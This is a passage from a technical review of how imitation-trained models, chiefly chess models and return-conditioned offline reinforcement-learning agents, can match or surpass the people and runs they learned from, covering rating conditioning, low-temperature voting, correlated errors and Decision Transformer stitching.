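| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the random positions, the vector more than doubled the larger model's win rate. Much of the drop in win rate had come from predicting weak play. Karvonen's intervention corrected that prediction but recovered only about half of the drop. The rest may reflect real difficulty with strange positions, or the crudeness of the method, since too large a vector makes the model produce random characters.

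On normal boards, adding the vector gained the larger model less than three points, while subtracting it lost nearly 58. Karvonen attributes this to the gap between the players in the data, who averaged 1690, and the model, which played at about 1500. The model was already predicting the moves of players better than itself, so steering it toward still stronger players could improve its play only slightly. The large gain came only where the context had led the model to imitate the wrong players.

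### What a low rating changes inside the network

Maia-2 often finds the best move at a high rating setting and blunders in the same position at a low one. The low setting might stop the network from detecting a threat, or the network might detect the threat and predict that a weak player would miss it.

Jiao and colleagues tested these explanations with 172 chess concepts that a program can check exactly, such as whether a piece is under threat. They trained simple classifiers to read each concept from Maia-2's internal state. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical concept accuracy varied by about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings. Classifiers trained at one setting also worked at the others. The information was therefore present in the network even when it predicted a blunder.

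They then tried to get better moves from the low-rating internal states. They froze the whole network except its output layer, which turns the final internal state into a score for each move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts, they retrained a separate copy of this layer to give the move Maia-2 already chose at its highest rating setting. On new positions involving the same concept, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. At the settings where Maia-2 had previously gone wrong, the share of predicted moves that ignored the threat or other concept fell from 94% to 4%.

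In another version of the experiment, the output layer, trained only on internal states from the highest setting, still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. The low-rating states were evidently similar enough to the high-rating ones for the same layer to work on both.

The 82.8% does not measure general chess ability, because the researchers chose positions where Maia-2 blundered at the lowest setting and found the best move at higher ones. When Jiao and colleagues tested each retrained layer on concepts it had not been retrained on, it did worse on average than the original layer in every band but the lowest. Because the correct answers came from Maia-2's own play at its highest setting, the experiment could recover that level of play but not exceed it. In the 1800–1999 band, the share of best moves rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%.

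The experiment shows that a model imitating a weak source may have abilities that don't appear in its output. The experiment gives no reason to expect the model to have hidden abilities beyond what it shows at the highest setting.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines how the rating affects computation in a version of Maia-3 with eight successive layers. Each layer has 16 attention heads, which combine information from different squares. Litman removed the output of each of the 128 heads in turn, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how the score of a chosen move changed. The network's weights stayed the same throughout.

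Litman began with forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, and used only forks of the king and queen. As the rating rose, heads in later layers had more influence on the score. The average depth of that influence, weighted by the size of each head's effect, moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the piece that made the fork. It increased at each of the 18 steps for every type of piece.

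As the rating rose, the scores of blunders also came to depend on later layers, by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer, even though most of those blunders became much less probable. The shift was therefore not just a sign of growing confidence in a good move.

The two studies suggest that a rating changes how the network uses information it computes at every rating. Neither found that a higher rating makes the network look further ahead. The concepts Jiao and colleagues tested describe the current board, not plans over several moves. In Litman's tests on chess puzzles, the shift was about the same whether the solution was checkmate in one move or in three. If strong human players calculate further than the network can in its fixed number of layers, changing the rating input will not make it calculate as far as they do.

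### Why not train only on strong games?

A developer who wants strong play could discard the weak games instead of giving the model a rating. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, tried this with models that must work out the position from only a list of moves. They trained one model of 28 million parameters on 9.6 million games from the whole rating range. They trained a second model of the same size on a data set of similar size, made up of games by strong players, chess puzzles and some extra material.

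The filtered model was weaker and lost a 100-game match against the unfiltered model. Its rate of illegal moves rose from 1.06% to 1.82%. It predicted opening moves more accurately, 53.8% against 50.0%, but its accuracy in endgames fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. Li and Jiang's explanation is that weak players reach messy positions that strong players avoid, and the model needs examples of them to learn where the pieces are. A classifier applied to the models' internal states supported this. The two models represented standard positions almost equally well, but the filtered one did worse on unusual positions.

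Conditioning avoids this loss, since the weak games can teach the model the rules and the board while the rating indicates which players to imitate. Li and Jiang kept all the games and the rating input, but weighted the highest-rated games about 20 times as heavily as the lowest-rated in training. The small model trained this way beat its unweighted counterpart by 40 wins to 23, with 37 draws. A larger model, with 120 million parameters, beat its unweighted counterpart by 41 to 24, with 35 draws. If the models were equally strong, each result would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty, so the evidence that weighting helps is moderate.

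The larger weighted model then played 253 bullet games on Lichess without search and reached a rating of 2570. Each side has only a minute or two in bullet, so human opponents have less time to calculate than in blitz. Lichess also rates the two separately, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Allie's shortfall.

A more extreme weighting of about 200 to 1 produced a model that had a lower prediction loss but played worse. It also seemed to break the rating control. In matches between the 2600 and 1200 settings, the higher setting won 27 to 13 with the moderately weighted model, but only 17 to 16 with the extreme one.

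With so few games, chance alone would produce a difference that large between the two models about one time in six. Li and Jiang attribute the weaker play to a loss of board tracking, but they measure tracking mainly by illegal moves, and the extreme model made none. That model also trained on twice as many games as the other, so the weighting was not the only difference between them.

Even the control that moves play in the right direction has a weak effect. A real player rated 1200 should score about one point in 3,000 games against a player rated 2600. A result of 27 to 13 corresponds to a difference of about 130 rating points, or less if there were also draws, which is under a tenth of the 1,400 points requested. Sampled Allie did much better at the lower end of the scale, where it performed at 1134 against 1100-rated players, close to the rating it was given.

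Using only strong games can still help as the final stage of training. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) first trained a 210-million-parameter model on 1.07 billion games between players rated at least 1800. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised its strength from 1837 to 1890, measured against a restricted version of Stockfish. Five attempts to continue training Li and Jiang's small model on strong games made it worse, but their larger model gained an estimated 50 to 100 points from 60,000 games by the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura.

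### Asking for strength in words

A written prompt is more flexible than a number, but the model has to learn how the words relate to the moves. Siu and Istead started with a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. They froze the network and trained additional layers to adjust its choices according to a prompt, which could mention ratings, openings or time limits. The training examples were human games paired with prompts built from their recorded details.

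The resulting model's move probabilities changed fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt rose. At ratings far below those in the training data, it partly reverted to choosing stronger moves. Siu and Istead attribute this to the underlying engine network, which had never imitated beginners. They tested only whether the model predicted human moves and did not have it play live games, so its playing strength at each requested rating is unknown.

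Badanin measured playing strength after written requests. He trained CHSM8 to follow descriptions of playing style, such as "castle queenside and storm the enemy king with your pawns". The model followed many of these well. With that prompt, 98% of its castling was queenside halfway through the main style training. Requests for strong or weak play had no measurable effect on its strength. Even with "play like an 800 rated player" or "play badly on purpose", its strength stayed within the margin of error of the 1794 it reached without a prompt.

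The model failed in this way because the descriptions in its training data were all paired with games by strong players. It had no examples from which to learn that "800 rated" means different moves from "2200 rated". A conditioning signal can select only for differences that accompanied it in training, even if its meaning is clear to a person.

Prompts that named particular bad habits did weaken the model's play. Instructions to bring the queen out early and push random pawns lowered its strength to 1637, and instructions to move instantly and ignore every threat lowered it to 1605.

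## When does a model beat every player it learned from?

The chess models in the last section fell short of the strongest players they were meant to imitate. Zhang and colleagues removed the strong players from the training data, gave their three models no ratings, and changed only how software picked a move from each model's probabilities. Two of the models then played well above the highest rating in their training data.

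### Lowering the temperature

As the first section explained, a model that samples from perfectly learned probabilities in this setting gets the average of its players' scores, so it cannot beat the best of them. Sampling this way is equivalent to picking one of the players at random for each move and letting that player choose.

To beat all the players, software has to draw moves from something other than the learned probabilities. Lowering the temperature does this. In its usual form, the rule is

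p_τ(y | x) ∝ p(y | x)^(1/τ)

where p is the learned probability of response y in situation x, and τ is the temperature. As τ approaches zero, the most probable response takes all the probability.

### Scattered errors and a shared blunder

Suppose that in one position every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among twelve worse moves, so each worse move has a probability of 5%. In a second position, 45% of the players choose the best move and 55% choose the same tempting blunder. The table shows how often the model plays the best move.

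| Temperature | Errors scattered over twelve moves | 55% share one blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 12% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The players do slightly better in the second position, yet at temperature zero the model always gets the first position right and the second one wrong. It chooses the wrong move whenever any single wrong move is more popular than the right one. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the experts, though a move needs only a plurality to win. They prove that the model beats the best expert at some low temperature if and only if it does so at temperature zero.

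In the first position, a long enough record of one player who errs at random would work as well as a crowd. A crowd helps when players have different bad habits. Say one player chooses the best move 40% of the time and a particular bad move the other 60%, and a second player does the same with a different bad move. Each player's most common choice is wrong, but when the two are averaged, the best move has 40% and each bad move has 30%, so the model's top choice is the best move.

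The vote can also succeed when very few people know the answer. Zhang and colleagues consider experts who each know a different area perfectly and guess at random everywhere else. With ten experts and twenty possible answers, averaging their predictions gives the right answer a probability of 14.5% and each wrong answer 4.5%. On a test that covers the ten areas equally, each expert scores 14.5%, while a model that always picks the most probable answer scores 100%. This works as long as the nine experts who don't know the answer don't agree on a wrong one.

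### Three models with capped ratings

Zhang and colleagues trained separate 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games from January to October 2023, with player ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training text contained only each game's moves and result, which the models processed one character at a time. The models could output illegal moves, and a model lost the game if all five of its attempts at a move were illegal.

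Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. Zhang and colleagues had estimated the ratings of those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142 from several hundred games against Maia networks on Lichess.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper also gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Even a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against an opponent rated 1000. These two models passed their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 did not pass its cap.

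The ratings come from games against engines, not against people like those whose games trained the models. But the result has some independent support. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that each of the nine original Maia networks plays above the rating range of its training games. They likened Maia-1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose individual mistakes average out.

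To find where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at near-zero temperature against the weakest Stockfish level. For each move the model made, they sampled 100 alternatives from it at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. Low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with little change in many positions and more than five points in some. Games lasted about 38 moves on average, so modest gains could add up. This fits the last section's calculation that one losing blunder in a hundred moves can lower a player's rating by about 120 points.

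The vote mainly made the model play less badly. At near-zero temperature, it chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1. So in most positions, the most popular move among players rated below 1000 was still not the best one.

In a further test, lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it does not show that the models beat their sources, because the test did not compare them with the people who wrote the training text.

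### Why the third model stopped at its cap

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games capped at 1500 were not diverse enough. They describe a 1000-rated player as like a "noisy" 1500-rated player, but say a 1500-rated player is not like a noisy 2000-rated one. Voting can remove noise, but it can't add knowledge that few of the voters have.

To test this, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. They used the entropy of the moves, a standard measure of spread, divided by its maximum for that number of legal moves. Moves varied most in the games capped at 1000, less in those capped at 1300 and least in those capped at 1500.

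Their explanation predicts this ordering, but three data sets are weak evidence. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measure leaves out many of the positions where games are decided. It also counts a spread of good moves the same as a spread of bad ones.

Another possible explanation is that a network of this kind and size can't play much better than roughly 1500. Karvonen's larger chess model, which had the same number of parameters and also read games one character at a time, played at about 1500 too, although the players in its data were better than that on average. Training a larger network on the same capped games would help separate the two explanations. Allie's greedy version gained from taking the top move but stayed far below its 2500 setting, which is compatible with either explanation.

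### Three routes past the best source

Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. *Skill denoising* removes noise, *skill selection* relies on whichever source knows the subject, and *skill generalization* combines what different sources know.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, with fictional names so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand. Simulated experts, each with their own mix of true and false beliefs, wrote short paragraphs about this world. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs, then asked them to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

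#### Denoising

Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts. For every other fact, the expert believed a randomly corrupted version, such as one with the wrong country. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model's top answer was right more than 80% of the time. On a typical question, about twenty experts gave the right answer and the other eighty were spread over many wrong ones. At temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. This route needs diversity in the form of many experts whose errors are independent.

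#### Selection

As the first section explained, selection works when people write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert an accuracy s in each topic. When a fact came up, the expert wrote it down with probability

αs + (1 − α)

At α = 1, experts write in proportion to their accuracy. At α = 0, they write everything they believe, whether or not they know the topic. The experiments used values of α from 0.8 to 1, with experts who knew 1% or 10% of all the facts. Given enough experts, the models reached nearly perfect accuracy, and accuracy rose with α. The models benefit here from experts who know different things, provided that the experts mostly write about what they know.

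Abreu and colleagues present selection as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share. But as they describe the experiment, the false beliefs were again random, so the vote probably explains part of the result.

Selection would have to be much stronger to overcome a real shared misconception. Suppose one expert in a hundred knows a fact for certain, and the other ninety-nine all believe the same falsehood, so their accuracy is zero. The truth appears more often than the falsehood only if 99 × (1 − α) < 1, which requires α above about 0.99. At α = 0.9, the falsehood appears about ten times as often as the truth.

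#### Combining

The third experiment tested the model on questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who wrote a film, and another might know what award that writer received. The model had to name the award given the film's title. These experts made no mistakes, and the model learned almost all the individual facts. It also saw up to 80,000 two-step questions that one expert could answer alone.

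With all 80,000 examples, a language model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the questions that required combining knowledge from different experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%, but rewording the two-step examples had no effect. Letting the model write down the intermediate answer first raised the score to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into selection, because some expert can answer the question at each step.

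They also argue that a model that prefers simple solutions should learn to chain facts once it has seen more two-step examples than there are single facts, because storing the facts and a rule for chaining them takes less room than storing every two-step answer. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, the experiment met this condition unless the chaining rule itself takes a lot of room. Yet the model missed about two thirds of the new questions when it had to answer directly. It seems that either the preference for simplicity is weaker than they assume or the network can't easily carry out both steps at once.

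Of the three routes, only combining meets the highest standard in the first section, because the right answer need not appear anywhere in the data. In denoising and selection, at least one source has already given the right answer. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown that low temperature removes errors, not that it produces new abstract reasoning. Their theory also assumes that the situations in the test resemble those in training, and they say an account of reasoning would have to drop that assumption. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

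### How independent are people's mistakes?

Low temperature would remove nearly all of weak players' random slips, but some of their mistakes are predictable. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* reports that each Maia network was best at predicting players in its own rating range, so players at a given level tend to make characteristic choices. When a player left the queen to be captured for free, Maia predicted the exact mistake more than 25% of the time. A network that always plays its most probable move would make the same mistake in those positions. Many of the other blunders presumably varied enough between players for low temperature to remove them.

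Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. They counted a move as a blunder if it threw away a certain win or draw. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left, so mistakes were concentrated in particular positions. A vote among players can still find a good move in these positions if the players who go wrong choose different moves. But many of the positions had only one possible blunder, so everyone who went wrong there made the same move.

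Sometimes a mistake is so common among players that it becomes the model's most probable move. Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2's most probable move at its lowest rating setting was a blunder that reduced the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Because they selected the positions for these blunders, the total doesn't show how common such positions are in ordinary games. At the lowest rating setting, a low temperature would have made the blunder certain, but a higher rating setting corrected it in every case.

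Lowering the temperature removes mistakes that few players share, while conditioning on a higher rating can remove mistakes that weak players share but strong players avoid. Neither method helps when strong players share the mistake too.

### What correlation does to a vote

Even a moderate tendency to err together greatly reduces the value of a large crowd. Suppose each of N voters is right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two voters' being right is ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of voters who are right:

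variance = p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance disappears as N grows. Otherwise it approaches p(1 − p)ρ, however many people vote.

If voters each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a large enough vote is almost always right. With a correlation of 0.21 between their errors, the share of correct voters varies from question to question with a standard deviation of about 22 points. If that spread is roughly bell-shaped, the majority is wrong on about a third of the questions, so even an unlimited number of voters raises accuracy only from 60% to about 67%.

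*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The correlation among the people who wrote a training set could be higher or lower, and it surely varies by subject.

The vote sometimes does worse than the best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 language models answer multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. If the same is true of people, voting will help less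 as the sources improve.

### Consistent falsehoods and shared lies

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with consistent ones. Krestnikov trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in the other each type of problem had one false rule that produced all its errors.

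Krestnikov then had the models solve test problems by taking the most probable output at each step. The model with 86 million parameters got 52.8% right after training on random errors, but only 35.5% after training on the false rule. The false rule gave the same wrong answer to a given problem every time, whereas random errors were spread across many wrong answers.

In a related experiment, Krestnikov found that the frequency of the false rule mattered a great deal. When 60% of the solutions followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80%, it did so in 90%. He regards the consistent errors as a controlled version of the known finding that language models repeat common human falsehoods.

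None of these experiments involved lying, but the same arithmetic applies to lies. Lies usually benefit the liar, so people with the same motive tend to tell the same lie, whereas honest mistakes can go in any direction. Suppose 55% of people selling a damaged car write "no accidents" and 45% admit the damage. When a model trained on their advertisements writes one for such a car, it admits the damage 45% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature zero. Selection may not help either, because the sellers who know most about the damage, and perhaps write the most advertisements, may also have the most to gain from hiding it.

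## Does asking for a high score work in offline reinforcement learning?

Low-temperature sampling and voting select from responses that are already probable under the model. When the recordings include scores, as in games and control tasks, a developer can instead use *return-conditioned imitation*, which conditions the model on a high return (total score).

Asking for a high score can raise a model from the level of its average source to that of the best runs in the data. This requires that actions have predictable results and that the data contain complete runs as good as the one requested. The basic method usually fails when the model must combine parts of poor runs into a good one. The most helpful fixes add an estimate of how promising each situation is.

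### What the model receives and predicts

The idea dates from 2019, when two groups proposed "upside-down reinforcement learning" and "reward-conditioned policies". Both methods gave a network the desired reward as an input and had it predict the action, whereas many reinforcement-learning systems predict how much reward each action will bring and pick the one with the highest predicted reward. The 2019 methods were meant for systems that keep collecting new experience. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to fixed recordings, using the kind of network that underlies language models.

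To prepare a recording, the developer adds up the rewards from each step t to the end of the run. This sum is the *return-to-go*:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

The run then becomes a sequence R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂ and so on, where R̂ is the return-to-go, s the situation and a the action. The network receives the most recent steps, usually 30 in Atari games, and learns to predict each action from the current return-to-go, the current situation and the earlier steps.

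When the model acts, future rewards are not yet known and can't be added up, so the user supplies a target total. Suppose the target is 50. The model predicts an action for a run with 50 points still to come, and the software carries it out. If the action earns 3 points, the software lowers the target to 47, and the model predicts the next action.

When the model was given only the current step, without the earlier ones, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps may help the network identify which of the policies in the data is acting, much as earlier statements in a document indicate who wrote it.

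### Large gains when good runs are in the data

In one test by Chen and colleagues, a simulated agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty second room and reach a door in a third. The training recordings all came from random movement, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these recordings, behaviour cloning succeeded 1.6% of the time and Decision Transformer 94.6%.

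The model did about thirty times as well as its only source, so it passed both the average-source and best-source standards. It did not pass the highest standard, because roughly 300 of the recordings already showed an agent fetching the key and reaching the door. The gain is much larger than the rise from 42% to 56% in the earlier single-decision example, where many successes came from luck. In a simple grid of rooms, success depends almost entirely on the agent's moves.

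Chen and colleagues also used D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated control tasks. The table shows their average results for three walking bodies, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. CQL is a method that learns the value of each action.

| Source of the recordings | Behaviour cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half-trained policy | 61.4 | 61.4 | 60.5 |
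| A policy's whole training up to that level | 22.9 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| The half-trained policy and an expert | 58.7 | 100.8 | 90.7 |

Asking for a high return did not help when all the data came from one policy, presumably because the policy acted too similarly in its good and bad runs. With recordings from a policy's whole training, the model scored on average about as well as a clone of the half-trained policy, which was the best source in the data. With the mixed recordings, it reached the expert's level.

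A simpler method often does as well as asking for a high score. *Top-percentage cloning* imitates only the highest-scoring runs. Across eight sets of D4RL recordings, cloning the top 10% averaged 56.7, compared with 56.1 for Decision Transformer. But the developer has to find the right percentage by trying several in the task itself, which pure offline learning does not allow.

The difference appears when data are scarce. On 1% of a set of Atari recordings, cloning the top tenth scored 28.5 in Breakout, cloning everything scored 138.9, and Decision Transformer scored 267.5. As in Li and Jiang's chess experiment, the network evidently learned something from the poor games that it did not learn from the good ones alone. In Qbert, however, cloning everything did slightly better than Decision Transformer. The Breakout average is also very uncertain because there were only three training runs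 per game.

### Three conditions for getting what you ask for

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when the method is sure to succeed. Let a task last H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, and let f(s) be the return that the user requests in situation s. Their theorem has three conditions:

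1. Coverage: from every starting situation, at least a fraction α of the sources' runs earn exactly the requested return.
2. Near-determinism: every action has a usual reward and a usual next situation, and anything else happens with probability at most ε.
3. Consistency: the request falls by each reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r, where s′ is the next situation.

If the model has learned the exact probabilities, the average return J(π_f) that it earns then satisfies

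E[f(s₁)] − J(π_f) ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

The left side is how far the return earned falls short of the return requested at the start. In a fully deterministic task, ε is zero, so the model earns exactly what the user requests. If the user requests the best achievable return, and that return occurs in the data, the policy is optimal.

A little randomness weakens the guarantee quickly. In a ten-step task where a tenth of the runs earn the requested return, an ε of 0.1% allows a shortfall of 1.2 points out of a possible 10. An ε of 1% allows 12 points, which is more than the maximum score, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound covers the worst case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give small examples where the shortfall comes within a constant factor of it.

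The coverage condition also requires the requested return to occur in the data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a result better than the best recorded run. A model can still beat its best source by consistently achieving a return that the source achieved only occasionally.

### When good runs are too rare

The theorem assumes unlimited data, and in some simple tasks no realistic amount is enough. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which only the sources' choices are random. At the start, an agent picks one of two rooms. In the first room the scoring action earns 1 point, but the sources take it only 10% of the time. In the second it earns half a point, and they take it 50% of the time. Once a source chooses the other action, that run stops scoring. The best plan is to enter the first room and take the scoring action at every step.

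Now suppose the user asks for 3 points. In the first room, a source has to make a 10% choice three times in a row, which happens once in a thousand attempts. In the second, it has to make a 50% choice six times in a row, which happens once in 64. Most runs that score 3 come from the second room, so the model goes there. Each further point requested multiplies the odds of the second room by 2.5.

The model goes to the first room only when asked for more than H/2 points, which is impossible to score in the second room. Runs that good make up at most 0.5 × 10^(−H/2) of the data. In a task of 20 steps, that is at most one run in 20 billion.

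A value-based method would need very little data here. Such methods use *dynamic programming*, which works out the value Q of an action from the reward it brings and the value of the best action available afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

This rule, written here for deterministic tasks, uses the recordings one step at a time. The sources take the 1-point action a tenth of the times it is available, so a modest number of recordings is enough to learn its value. The method can then identify repeating that action as the best choice, even though no source repeated it for long.

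### Joining parts of different runs

The same calculation lets value-based methods combine runs that each go wrong somewhere, a process called *stitching*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls stitching "the central limitation" of return-conditioned models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate it with a two-step task, put here in terms of a building.

Some recorded runs start at door A. Half of them turn left, which leads nowhere. The other half turn right, reach a junction and take the wrong exit, so every run from A scores 0. Other runs start at door B, walk to the same junction, take the correct exit and score 1. The model has to start at A. It could score 1 by turning right and then taking the correct exit, but no recorded run does both.

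No recorded run from door A scored 1, so the recordings don't show what to do when the user asks for 1 there. If the user asks for 0, the model always scores 0. It turns right half the time, and at the junction it has earned nothing yet, so the request is still 0 and it takes the wrong exit.

The user could break the consistency condition by changing the request to 1 at the junction. A model that receives only the current situation would then take the correct exit and succeed half the time. Decision Transformer also receives the history, and no run that began at A took the correct exit, so it would still have no example to copy.

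Dynamic programming solves the task immediately. The correct exit is worth 1, so turning right at A is worth 0 + 1 = 1, while turning left is worth 0.

A neural network might do better than this argument suggests by generalising beyond its data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated dot that had to move around a wall to a goal. In an easier version, the usual behaviour from the starting area took the dot to a place from which other recordings led to the goal. RvS, a return-conditioned network that receives no history, did almost as well in this version as the value-based methods, while Decision Transformer failed completely. In a harder version, many recordings from the starting area led the wrong way, and RvS failed too. It had succeeded in the easier version by following the usual behaviour, which happened to lead to the right place.

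### Tests against cloning and value-based methods

Brandfonbrener and colleagues then compared six methods: two return-conditioned ones (RvS and Decision Transformer), two value-based ones (IQL and TD3+BC), cloning of all the runs, and cloning of the top-scoring runs. In the first comparison, a dot had to reach a region in the middle of a plane, and the recordings came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. They changed the scoring but kept the same movements.

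When the score rose steadily as the dot approached the goal, the return-conditioned methods did well, though not as well as IQL. They had difficulty when only the goal region earned points. In the last version, a ring around the goal subtracted points. Because the ring was larger than the goal, a random walk that reached the goal usually lost more than it gained, so few or no recordings had a positive return. The return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve a positive return. TD3+BC was sometimes unstable in these tests, so learning values is not always a safe choice either.

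On most of the D4RL recordings tested, the two value-based methods, IQL and TD3+BC, beat both kinds of cloning and both return-conditioned methods. The gap was widest in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and the sources wander so much that the model has to combine parts of their routes. Chen and colleagues had found Decision Transformer stronger overall than CQL, but IQL and TD3+BC are newer than CQL, and the earlier comparison did not include AntMaze.

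Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned method, performed best on one set of human recordings. The data were only 25 demonstrations of the "pen" task, in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen. The demonstrations were good but imperfect, and frequent rewards made it possible to tell better from worse. IQL performed about as well as return-conditioned methods in general but worse than Decision Transformer, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. The value-based methods performed better when the data were instead 5,000 recordings of an expert policy.

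All these results come from three training runs per method, using the best of a few settings for each. They suggest that return conditioning works well with a small set of competent but uneven demonstrations. The experiments compared the methods only with each other, so they don't show whether the model handled the pen better than the people did.

### One model for 41 Atari games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*. They trained a single network with 200 million parameters on 4.1 billion steps of recorded play from 41 Atari games. The recordings came from DQN, a reinforcement-learning program, and covered its training from beginner to expert play.

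Their model chooses its own target. Before each action it predicts how likely each return R is, and the software shifts those probabilities towards high returns:

log P(R | expert) = log P(R) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

With κ set to 10 and returns between −20 and 100, each extra 12 points multiplies a return's odds by about 2.7. This favours high returns to which the model already assigns a reasonable probability, since an almost impossible return stays improbable after the shift. The software draws a target return from the shifted probabilities, uses the model to predict an action for that target, and repeats this at each step.

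The typical score in the training data was 101% of a human player's, and the model reached 126%. Both figures are averages over the middle half of the games. Lee and colleagues report that the model beat behaviour cloning in 31 of the 41 games, although it is ahead in 35 in their list of raw scores, sometimes by almost nothing. In Seaquest it averaged 5,174 points, compared with 1,176 for cloning. It did worse in Double Dunk, where it lost by an average of 10.6 points and cloning lost by 1.5.

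They also trained smaller models on only the top tenth of runs in each game. This filtering improved behaviour cloning but made the return-conditioned model worse. The return-conditioned model trained on all the data did best, so the weak runs were again useful when return labels distinguished them from the strong ones.

Lee and colleagues also compared the model with the best score anywhere in its training data. The model did better in a number of games, which would meet the highest of the three standards. But they counted only its top three runs in each game, whereas their usual scores average 16, because they thought the best demonstration should be compared with the model's best play. The result is evidence that the model can sometimes surpass everything in the data, but it doesn't show how well the model does in a typical run. They also trained the 200-million-parameter model only once.

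One plausible explanation is that an Atari score builds up over a long game, so a player can set a record without new tactics by playing well for longer than anyone in the data did. The model saw only four frames at a time and chose a new target at every step, so it didn't have to follow the course of any single recorded game.

### Requesting the best return available from here

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, identify the consistency condition as the obstacle to stitching, or combining steps from different runs. If the user first requests a return from the data and then only subtracts the rewards received, as this condition requires, the model can at best match a run that earned that total. In their small example, three recorded runs score 75, 80 and 81. The best consistent request earns 81, although stitching would earn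 more.

Their method drops the condition and, at every step, requests the highest return that any recorded run earned from the current situation. Lee and colleagues' model had done something similar, as had a small demonstration by Chen and colleagues in which a model trained on random walks found the shortest paths through a graph. Liu and colleagues prove that this policy is at least as good as one that follows any consistent request from the data.

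In the building example, the method sets the target return to 0 at door A, since no run from there did better, and to 1 at the junction. A model without history then succeeds half the time. To correct the first turn as well, Liu and colleagues relabel the recordings, working backwards from the end. They label each run that reached the junction with the best return available from there, whatever the run went on to earn. The right turn at A is then labelled 1, and a model asked for 1 always turns right.

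In a deterministic task of H steps, H − 1 rounds of relabelling are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions in the data. The relabelling passes the junction's value back to door A, much as dynamic programming does. Relabelling does not solve the problem with random tasks, where Liu and colleagues acknowledge the result may be far from optimal.

In practice, few situations occur twice, so a second network has to estimate the best available return. Liu and colleagues had it predict a high quantile of the returns, such as the 95% quantile, which only 5% of runs from similar situations exceed. In a maze where 10% of the recordings showed the way to the goal, the 95% quantile worked and the 85% quantile failed. When only 1% did, the model needed the 99% quantile.

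On D4RL the improvement depended heavily on the task:

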